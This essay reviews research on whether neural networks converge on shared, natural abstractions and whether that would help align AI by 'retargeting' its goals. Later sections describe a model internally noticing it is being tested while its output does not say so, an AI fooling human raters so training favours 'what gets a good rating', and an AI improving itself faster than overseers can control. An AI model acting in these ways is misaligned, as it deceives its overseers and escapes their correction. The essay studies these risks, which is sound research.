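Some measures overstate the similarity of wide networks, which represent each input as a long list of numbers. One is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks' tables of the similarities between every pair of inputs. Long random lists are about equally unlike one another, so a table made from them has large values where an input is compared with itself and values near zero everywhere else. Two such tables look alike even if the networks are unrelated. The effect grows roughly in proportion to the length of the lists divided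 by the number of inputs, and in this research the lists contained up to eight times as many numbers as there were inputs.

Depth can also inflate similarity scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 chances to match well by luck. Larger networks tend to be both wider and deeper, so they could seem to converge as they grew even if they didn't.

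To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues calculated

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if that is negative,

where s is the original score and τ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. For example, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5. Each shuffle went through the same search for the best pair of layers. The team then re-examined 204 pairs of vision and language networks and measured how closely similarity followed a language network's ability.

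| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with ability, original | Correlation with ability, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | All similarities at once | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after rotating one representation to fit the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours | The ten closest inputs | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on how far apart they are or on their overall arrangement. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports a similar result from 204 pairs of models. It counts a relation shared by two networks only if the inputs are also about equally similar in both. About 84% of the original agreement remained under a loose version of this requirement, but that share fell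 substantially as the requirement became stricter.

### Fifteen million pictures

Even the surviving result depends on the number of pictures. If a collection contains only two photographs of cars, each will probably be the other's neighbour in any competent network. If it contains many, a photograph's neighbour in a vision network might be a car in the same pose, while its caption's neighbour in a language network might be a caption about the same model of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by searching for neighbours in much larger collections.

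| Collection | Score for ten neighbours | Score for one neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pictures | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million pictures | 0.008 | 0.001 |

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) objects that the drop is at least partly an effect of scale, because finding the same ten neighbours among millions is a much stricter test than finding them among a thousand. Koepke and colleagues' results partly support this, since the score stayed stable when they set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection. But pairs of language networks and pairs of vision networks kept much more of their agreement on the stricter test, so strictness alone can't explain why the score across pictures and text fell almost to zero. Vision and language networks seem to share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

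Longer captions can supply more of the missing details, and Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words. Agreement improved until captions reached somewhere between 100 and 250 words, then levelled off. On a measure that ranks all the distances between pictures, vision and language networks reached only 51–58% of the agreement found between vision networks. With CKA, which depends mostly on the broadest differences, they reached 83–92%.

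The team also checked whether newer language models continued the original trend, using 55 models in all. The trend did not continue on tests of reasoning and general knowledge, where a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing their average would have. It partly continued on two tests closer to ordinary text prediction. These results are evidence against the idea that vision and language networks will become identical if they keep improving, at least when the vision network stays fixed, as it did here.

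A low nearest-neighbour score is less clearly evidence against natural abstractions, because the translation theorem concerns information rather than distances. Imagine three lamps with brightnesses of 1, 4 and 8. One network stores these numbers, and another stores their base-2 logarithms, which are 0, 2 and 3. The middle lamp's nearest neighbour is the dimmest lamp in the first network and the brightest in the second. This lowers the score, even though each network's numbers can be calculated exactly from the other's. A low score is therefore evidence against a shared geometry, but the two networks could still have the same concepts.

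A high score can also mislead. If every cow in the pictures stands on grass, as in Steiner's example, two networks could agree perfectly while one detects cows and the other detects grass. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to an old philosophical puzzle, the disjunction problem, and argues that measures based on statistical association can't settle what a representation is about. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), there is also no consensus on what object the networks are supposed to converge to.

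### Translating without a dictionary

One can also try to translate one model's representations into another's, rather than score how similar they are. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) does this for models that represent whole passages of text. Its method, vec2vec, learns to map both models' representations into a common space without any data showing which ones come from the same text. This should be possible only if the two sets of representations have a similar geometric shape.

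For one pair of models, the test used 65,536 texts in batches of 8,192. For 99% of the texts, the translated representation was closest to the second model's own representation of the same text. Without translation, the correct text ranked 4,169th on average, about the rank expected by chance. The test texts came from the same collection as the training texts, which made the task easier.

The translation theorem doesn't establish whether anyone can find a translation in practice, but here an ordinary training procedure found one. However, the method translates whole passages without isolating the concepts in them, and both models were trained on human text. Koepke and colleagues point out that similar work matching pictures with text used restricted sets of images, and that these methods don't scale to realistic data.

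### A proof for linear networks

Nobody has proved that ordinary networks converge, but Ziyin and Chuang (2025) prove it for deep linear networks in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*. They show that noise in stochastic gradient descent causes the convergence. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by w1 and then by w2, and the correct answer requires w1 · w2 = 4. The pairs (1, 4), (2, 2) and (½, 8) all give identical predictions, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which pair training produces.

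Training on small random batches can. The answers in the training data contain some noise, so each batch pushes the weights a little even after the network has reached the lowest possible error. Ziyin and Chuang treat the effect as an extra penalty. The training procedure in effect minimises

average error + η · average of (size of the correction)²,

where η is the size of the training steps. In the tiny network the penalty is proportional to w1² + w2², which is 17 for the pair (1, 4), 64.25 for (½, 8) and only 8 for (2, 2). Noise therefore pushes the network towards (2, 2). In a larger network, the same pressure fixes the relative distances between all the representations and leaves only their rotation and overall scale undetermined.

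The theorem says that the two networks can learn from "different data", but this has a narrow meaning. Both networks learn the same answers from the same underlying examples, and only the encoding of the inputs differs. For example, one network might receive a measurement in units that make its numbers four times larger. The proof lists at least six ways to lose the perfect match:

- **Weight decay**, a common penalty on large weights, makes the hidden layers depend on the encoding. In the simplest two-layer case, a measurement that arrives four times too large is still twice too large in the hidden layer.
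- **Training without noise**, in infinitely small steps, leaves the result dependent on the starting weights.
- **Transforming the answers** for one network changes its representation, even if the transformation loses no information.
- **Stopping at a poorer solution** prevents one network from matching another that has reached the lowest error.
- **Extra information** in one network's inputs changes what it represents, if the answers depend on that information.
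- **Very steep solutions** can be out of reach, because training steps of a finite size overshoot them.

The third and fifth items matter most for the Universality Hypothesis. Even in this favourable setting, networks with different targets or different evidence need not converge, much as Harwood argued about goals and senses. The mechanism also differs from the three that Huh and colleagues proposed. The competing solutions all compute the same function, so they are equally capable. The middle layers of these linear networks do little except rotate their input, so it is unclear how far the result applies to networks that must build complicated concepts.

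Experiments on small non-linear networks show that training history can have a lasting effect on their representations. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compares networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits through different training histories. In one test, with rotated digits, the two groups reached accuracies of 98.73% and 98.69%, but their representations remained different. Longer training didn't remove the difference in the main experiment, where the average gap between representations was 0.15 after 10,000 updates and 0.19 in the five pairs that continued to 50,000. Recognising digits is a narrow task, so Wentworth could reasonably reply that his claim is about more general systems. But the results do rule out the simple argument that networks which behave alike must represent things alike.

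### Putting activations into words

Comparing networks with one another doesn't show that they use human concepts. One way to investigate whether they do is to check how much of a network's internal state people could express in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes a method for doing this with language models.

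An activation is the list of numbers that a layer of the model produces at one point in a text. The method starts from two copies of the model. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, measured by

fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean).

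Before this training, both copies practised on summaries of texts written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. The fraction was typically 0.3–0.4 after this practice and reached 0.6–0.8 after the training itself.

The two copies could achieve good reconstruction with a private code that only looks like English, so the team also checked in other ways whether the descriptions mean what they appear to mean. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions mentioned a rabbit before the model began the second line. The researchers edited the descriptions, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then reconstructed activations from the old and new descriptions and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

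Another check compared the claims in the descriptions with the actual text. Many details were false, although they usually fitted the theme. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. Claims that appeared at several neighbouring points in the text were more likely to be true. The team also made the prompts of eleven tests more realistic. The descriptions then mentioned being in a test less often or about as often, as one would expect if they reflected something real in the model.

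Together these checks suggest that ordinary language can carry much of the information in a language model's activations. This supports claim 1d, that people and machine-learning models both use natural abstractions, but only in a rather easy case, because the model had learned from human writing and a copy of it wrote the descriptions. The unexplained 20–40% might be unimportant detail, or it might include concepts that people have no words for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method would provide a harder test if someone could adapt it to a network that had never seen human language, such as one trained only on molecular structures.

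### The same world or the same records

Most of the evidence so far has the same problem, because nearly all the networks were trained on text and photographs made by people, often from the same websites. The networks may share concepts because the structure of the world leads to them, or because their training data came from the same human records.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether sharing training data makes networks' representations more similar. They trained pairs of networks with the same design and varied the proportion of training examples each pair shared, from none to all. Similarity, measured by CKA, generally rose with the overlap for both image classifiers and small language models.

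They then kept the pictures identical and varied the task. Each picture had a shape, a digit and a colour. At the lowest overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the next level, each learned to name two attributes, one of them shared, and at the highest both named all three. Similarity again rose with the overlap. The mutual information between overlap and similarity was 0.36 for data alone, 0.57 for tasks alone and 0.75 when both data and tasks overlapped. The experiments used different datasets, so these figures are only a rough guide to which factor matters more.

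The result about tasks supports Harwood, since networks trained on the same pictures developed less similar representations when their tasks differed. The result about data is harder to interpret, because it shows that shared examples contribute to convergence but not that they account for all of it. Even the pairs of networks with no examples in common were trained on pictures from the same collection, which reflects one set of human choices about what to photograph and how to label it. Li and colleagues also studied only small networks.

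Shared architecture is another possible cause. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained weights have an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training. If so, training made these models less alike, and the similarity that remained may owe a lot to their common architecture. Width inflates CKA, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Gröger and colleagues confirmed for the original set that better language models share more neighbours with vision models. A common architecture doesn't explain this trend, because the better and worse language models have much the same design.

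Some of the best evidence against the shared-records explanation comes from chemistry and biology. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares models of molecules, materials and proteins on five datasets. The models differed in design, type of input and training task, yet their representations were significantly aligned and became more alike as performance improved. Human captions and photographs can't explain this alignment. But chemists chose which molecules to include, and much of the data on molecules and materials comes from calculations that use similar approximations to quantum mechanics. The models could therefore be converging partly on scientists' shared methods.

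Huh and colleagues also compare networks with brains, citing evidence that networks trained on images resemble animals' visual systems. Monkeys don't learn to see from internet images, but they have eyes much like ours and live among objects of similar sizes. Huh and colleagues also cite research showing that the choice of training data strongly affected how well networks matched the brain.

The two explanations overlap because human records are partly a product of the world. For example, people photograph trees and have a word for them partly because trees are easy to pick out. To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the world and the style of the records independently.

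A simulation like the workshop of gears would allow both. One pair of networks could learn from workshops that obey the same laws but have different sensors, different rules for choosing what to record and no recordings in common. Another pair could share sensors and recording rules but learn from workshops with different laws, such as one where a turning gear no longer turns its neighbours. The first pair should agree more if the world drives convergence, and the second pair should agree more if the records do. To measure agreement, the experimenters could show both networks in a pair the same new scenes, each through its own sensors, and check whether a simple function turns one network's representation into the other's. They would need shuffled baselines and large samples, for the reasons that Gröger's and Koepke's teams found.

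Outside a simulation, researchers could compare a network trained on people's photographs with one trained on data that nobody framed or captioned, such as radar or sound from automatic stations. Some human influence would remain, because people design the instruments and choose where to put them. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which reports parallel structure in vision and language models, acknowledges that fully independent training data is unattainable at the scale of today's large models. It describes separating the effects of shared data from those of shared world structure as an open question.

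None of the studies above controls the overlap between training datasets while also varying the kind of record they contain. Li and colleagues controlled the overlap but used one kind of record at a time. The comparison of scientific models used data other than text and photographs but didn't control how much training data the models shared. A natural next step would be to train several scientific models on separate sets of molecules, with properties measured in the laboratory for some models and calculated for others, and see how much of the alignment remains.

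## Whether shared abstractions would make AI easier to align

Even if trained systems share most human concepts, an AI that understands people perfectly could still work against them, so the agenda needs further steps before it helps with alignment. Wentworth laid out these steps in *The Plan − 2023 Version*, and wrote in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that the plan hadn't changed much.

### Retargeting the search

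Researchers would first learn enough about abstraction and agency to read an AI's internal concepts reliably. They would then look through those concepts for a good target for the AI. Finally, they would write that target into the AI's internals, in the format the AI uses for its concepts, so that its problem-solving ability serves the new goal. Wentworth calls this last step "retargeting the search".

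Search here means considering possible plans, predicting where they lead and choosing the best one. In the simplest design, the AI chooses the plan p with the highest value of

G(predicted outcome of p).

Nearly all of the AI's ability lies in thinking of plans and predicting their outcomes. G only ranks the results, so somebody who found G inside the AI could replace it without changing anything else. One of the main objections to this approach is that real AI systems may not have a separate G.

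Wentworth's baseline is the method behind ROME, a technique for editing facts stored in a language model. Researchers find a simple component of the network that seems to correspond to a concept, then add a small correction. He thinks such edits are unreliable because the components are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. He attributes this to researchers treating units that are easy to measure, such as single neurons, as the network's natural units. He compares this to a manager who splits a project between two teams without studying the work. The teams are supposed to affect each other only through the budget for office space, so the manager approves one team's plan for a giant testing machine that will shake the whole building.

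If researchers label part of a network "honesty", they also need to know that it matches what people mean by the word, including in unfamiliar situations.

The match doesn't have to be perfect. Let U(x) be how good an outcome x really is, and let V(x) be the score that the AI's target gives it. Suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. If x is the outcome with the highest V and y is the one with the highest U, then

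U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε.

If the scores run from 0 to 100 and never differ by more than 1 point, the AI's choice is at most 2 points worse than the best possible outcome. The danger is situations where the two scores differ greatly, because a powerful search tends to find them. Wentworth's example is the story of a Soviet nail factory that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails when planners counted its output, and big, useless chunks of metal when they weighed it.

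Wentworth thinks that some mathematical definitions can withstand this kind of pressure. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a device from leaking a secret by radio. The signal can have zero correlation with the secret and still leak information about it. For example, if the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the signal is its square, the correlation is zero, but the signal carries 0.92 bits of information about the secret. If the mutual information is zero, though, no adversary can learn anything about the secret from the signal. Wentworth hopes to find equally robust definitions for the concepts that matter in alignment.

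Natural latents don't yet meet that standard. Their error bounds limit the average error, weighted by the probabilities the agents assign, but the argument about U and V requires a bound that holds for every outcome. Suppose Alice's and Bob's versions of a yes-or-no concept give opposite answers in one case out of a million. The entropy of one version given the other is then only about 0.00002 bits, an excellent match by the standards of the theorems. But an AI searching for extreme outcomes could end up in the cases where the two versions disagree.

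### Four reasons to want a theory of abstraction

Wentworth doesn't expect events to follow this plan exactly. He looks for problems that would obstruct many different plans. Someone trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940, for example, would have benefited from getting good at making prototypes and measuring the fields inside materials, whichever design eventually worked. He believes understanding abstraction is a problem of this kind, and Chan, Lang and Jenner's distillation gives four reasons for thinking so.

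If the Universality Hypothesis is true, interpretability is more likely to succeed, and alignment might mostly mean pointing an AI at concepts it already has. If it is false, researchers may need to put more work into making AI systems use human concepts. A reader of the distillation illustrated the difference with an example of Yudkowsky's, in which someone wants an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell but not molecule by molecule. People could just ask this of an AI that already thinks of strawberries as made of cells, but an AI with alien concepts might not understand the request. Chan, Lang and Jenner agreed that it matters a great deal whether the hypothesis is true. They doubted that Wentworth's theory was the best way to find out, since interpretability researchers were already making progress by studying networks directly.

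The theory might also help to define what it means for an agent to have values. Economists often describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. But people value things like apples and music rather than particular quantum states, so a full definition has to explain what these higher-level things are. Wentworth meets the same problem when he tries to define something that makes copies of itself, such as a bacterium. He wants a procedure that could find any such thing in a detailed physical simulation. The copies never match atom for atom, so he thinks about 80% of the problem is defining what counts as a copy.

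Chan, Lang and Jenner found this plausible but weren't sure that a theory of abstraction has to come first. They pointed out that measure theory helps make probability rigorous, but that people can do a lot of useful probability without it. Wentworth replied that he didn't expect the need to be obvious to outsiders yet. He thinks people see it only after they try to solve these problems themselves and repeatedly get stuck because they lack a proper model of abstraction. That may be how he came to his view, but people who haven't made the attempt have little to assess.

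A more ambitious hope is that the theory would speed up alignment research in general. Researchers use words like "agency", "search" and "modularity" without robust definitions. If these are natural abstractions, a formal theory could let researchers check a proposed definition much as mathematicians check a proof. The critics thought this unlikely, partly because the theory describes physical things such as trees and gears, while agency seems closer to a mathematical concept that, like the number three, can turn up in places that share no information. They did see a possible link, since some mathematical patterns, such as the Fibonacci sequence, are also common in nature, and modularity might be similarly common in neural networks. Wentworth gave the project a higher chance of success than they did. The later theorems haven't settled the matter, because natural latents and condensation still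 start from what particular observables share.

### Reading an AI's concepts

The remaining reason is that a theory of abstraction could help people interpret neural networks. Wentworth thinks the main problem in interpretability is reliably finding out what a given part of a network corresponds to in the real world. He thinks most researchers instead try to turn the network into readable pseudocode, which doesn't by itself tell them what the variables stand for.

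Chan, Lang and Jenner replied that the two tasks are closely connected. Researchers usually understand a network's inputs, so if they can work out how the network transforms them, they can test guesses about what its internal units detect. Wentworth answered that a neural network already is a circuit with known inputs, so if knowing the circuit and its inputs were enough, there would be no interpretability problem. He accepted that this approach had worked for small circuits, such as the edge detectors in the early layers of image classifiers, but said that it quickly stopped working in later layers. One of the critics agreed about this but was unsure how Wentworth's theory would help. Their best guess was that researchers would use it to find the parts of a network that really are natural abstractions, then identify each one from a few examples of what activates it.

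Some of those later layers now look much clearer. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examines InceptionV1, an image classifier that supplied many early examples of polysemantic neurons. Researchers who first studied its last layer could interpret almost none of the neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

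Cammarata also did a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. About 90% had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had judged only 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable. Many apparent mixtures were extensions of a single idea. For instance, one neuron at first detected the letters "iy", later also detected "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself".

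These figures depend on how weak a response has to be before it is ignored and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the whole account a working hypothesis. If it is right, it supports Wentworth's expectation that trained networks would be full of structure that people can understand. He expected this partly because biologists had found so much of it in living cells. Mutations can connect almost any gene regulator to any other, yet the networks that evolve don't look random. But the account would also undermine his expectation that neurons are among the units researchers choose for convenience, because they would turn out to be natural units. Researchers would have discovered this by studying networks closely, without a theory of abstraction.

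Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether single neurons are useful for safety work. In openly available language models, neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer the models' behaviour worked about as well as methods that require training. These results are useful, but a powerful AI's target would have to be much more reliable than these detectors.

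Researchers can also read a network without deciding what its units are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method of translating activations into English to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. AI agents with access to the method also did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report early improvements to another tool, which reads out the concepts represented in a model's intermediate layers.

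In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it had reorganised its work around safety applications. The team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates more on work likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The work is urgent partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Translating activations into text has proved tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

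Wentworth could take some encouragement from this, since he had warned that breaking networks into components of the researchers' own choosing would go badly. But there are other explanations, including one he rejects, that networks are too complicated for any complete account people could follow. The change of priorities is better evidence about whether abstraction is a bottleneck than about natural latents, which it didn't test. Researchers have connected a good deal of what happens inside language models to the outside world without a theory of abstraction, so useful monitoring doesn't have to wait for one. Retargeting would need far greater reliability, which might still require a theory.

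### Whether human values are among them

Reading an AI's concepts would be of limited help if none of them were a suitable target for alignment. In the best case, human values would themselves be a natural abstraction, and Wentworth has described how this could make alignment easy. If many kinds of mind arrive at the same concepts, a network probably has concepts for whatever people want, and training only has to select the right one. In principle, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers would be enough to pick one concept out of a million, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Developers might then succeed just by rewarding good behaviour and fixing problems as they arose. Wentworth gave this about a 10% chance of working, although he expected the claim about shared concepts to hold.

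Shared abstractions may not make alignment easier, because the network could also have concepts very close to the intended one. Suppose people rate 10,000 of an AI's answers and the AI fools them 100 times. The concept "what people want" fails to match 100 of the ratings, while "what gets a good rating" matches them all. Training on the ratings therefore favours the wrong concept, and a network that already has both can learn to act on the wrong one just as easily.

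A reader of the 2025 update doubts that AI systems will have the right concepts. Love, humour and perhaps consciousness may be natural concepts for people only because of how human minds are built. Yudkowsky made a similar exception for concepts that involve an AI's own workings. The objection seems only partly right, because an AI can have a concept of humour without a sense of humour, just as people can understand bees' dances without dancing. An AI that predicts human writing well has to predict what people find funny. A joke also leaves evidence in many places, including the audience's laughter, the reviews and the people who repeat it, so a concept of what people find funny could be quite redundant.

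The reader's other argument is harder to answer. People's values change as they learn and reflect, and how they change probably depends on the details of human minds. The right target might therefore be what Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. Nobody has recorded the results of that reflection, and the existing records may be compatible with many different results. The theorems on natural latents cover only what agents can recover from the observables they share, so they give no reason to expect an AI to form this concept correctly. The reader thinks people would have to teach the AI this concept, and finds it hard to imagine how they would then point the AI's search at it.

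The plan leaves the choice of target open until researchers can read the AI's concepts, and they might settle for a target narrower than human values. A commenter on the update considered pointing an AI at a single research project, such as copying human minds onto computers so that the copies could later help stop anyone from building more dangerous AI. The commenter didn't think this would work, because other developers would probably build dangerous systems before the project produced results.

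### Changing what an AI wants

A historian can understand a tyrant's aims in detail without sharing them. Another commenter made the same distinction for AI systems, between an AI having concepts of human values and people being able to point at those concepts. A design similar to the human brain would make an AI more likely to have these concepts, but it wouldn't make them any easier to point at.

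Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems built like the human brain, has argued that the agenda doesn't focus on the most important bottlenecks in alignment. In his model of the brain, one part learns concepts from experience, while another part, mostly fixed by evolution, supplies the rewards that make some of those concepts attractive. Two minds could therefore learn the same concepts and want very different things. If AI systems work like this too, even a complete theory of abstraction wouldn't answer the hard question of which rewards and experiences would give them good motives.

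Retargeting is meant to avoid this problem by setting the goal directly instead of relying on rewards. Its critics reply that a mind may not keep its goal in any one place. One critic called the idea "nonsensical" as applied to human values, because people's long-term values seem to be spread across many habits, drives and principles. The critic imagined a smart person spending 50 years on a desert island with plenty of resources, and asked what small edit to their brain would make them spend much of that time on one number theory problem. The person would eventually wonder why they were working on it. An edit that stopped them from wondering would probably ruin their mathematics too, since solving a hard problem means constantly asking which questions are worth pursuing. Another option would be to implant false memories of a promised reward, but anyone who could make the promise convincing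 for 50 years could probably just offer a real reward. Making the person fascinated by the problem would be difficult if they had never studied anything like it.

A defender of retargeting answered that people can easily work out what they would do if they had completely different goals, and that these plans aren't much worse than the ones they make for themselves. People also repeatedly redirect their own search when they solve hard problems by splitting them into smaller ones. The critic agreed that an edit might redirect somebody for ten minutes, but didn't agree that this implies a mind stores its ultimate goal in a single place. After a few hours of thinking about the island, the critic was somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems.

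This looks like the weakest step in the plan. A capable AI can plausibly redirect its search for a short time, but alignment depends on what it does over long periods in which it can reconsider its aims. Retargeting would work only if advanced AI systems were much more neatly organised than people in this respect. An edit could also seem to work when it hadn't. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appear to hide it rather than remove it, and an old goal might survive an edit in the same way.

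Experience with current systems suggests that good motives are harder to produce than good concepts. Lindsey reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude learned from a vast amount of human writing and can discuss honesty in almost any context, so it probably doesn't lack the concept. This fits Byrnes's view that the main difficulty is not in learning concepts. Poor generalization is also a reason to want something like retargeting, because changing a concept that a model uses everywhere might affect its behaviour in situations that training on examples doesn't reach.

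### Whether there is enough time

Wentworth has often been optimistic about his progress. In April, September and December of 2021, he seemed to expect to run experiments soon, and by 2023 he had described the core theory as "80% nailed down". Chan, Lang and Jenner disagreed, because they counted several unsolved problems, such as how minds represent abstractions, as part of the core. In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell estimated that they would have to be three or four times as productive to feel basically on track. One reader took this to assume that AI would become dangerously capable in about ten years. If so, the work would take 30 to 40 years at their existing pace. Another reader thought five years more plausible, and to finish in that time they would have to be six to eight times as productive.

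People also disagree about how much work remains. The critic who proposed the desert island thinks that natural latents slightly improve our understanding of some very simple cases, and that asking for the formula for good concepts is like asking for the formula for a strong economy. The critic guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts, but later said it might be 1,000. Another reader strongly disagreed and ranked Wentworth's whole body of work third in the philosophy of alignment, despite doubting whether the mathematics was useful. These rankings are only impressions, but the comparison with an economy raises the serious possibility that there are no general principles of concepts like the few Wentworth is looking for, in which case working faster won't help.

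If time is short, Wentworth expects to hand some of the research to AI systems, but he thinks human understanding will still be the main limit, since people must be able to tell real progress from plausible rubbish. He therefore plans to keep working on the foundations until very late. The computer-checked proof of August 2026 fits his expectation fairly well, since language models helped Lorell find it but the proof offers little understanding. AI systems may speed up the proofs much more than the search for the right definitions, which Wentworth considers more important.

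Timing would be a problem even if researchers had a working method of retargeting. They would have to use it after the AI became capable enough to be useful but before it became too powerful to control. The critic of retargeting pointed out that this period could be very short. An AI that could do a century's worth of research on copying human minds in a month could do more than three years' worth in a day. If it spent that effort on improving itself, researchers might have only a few days to read its concepts, choose a target and change its goal.
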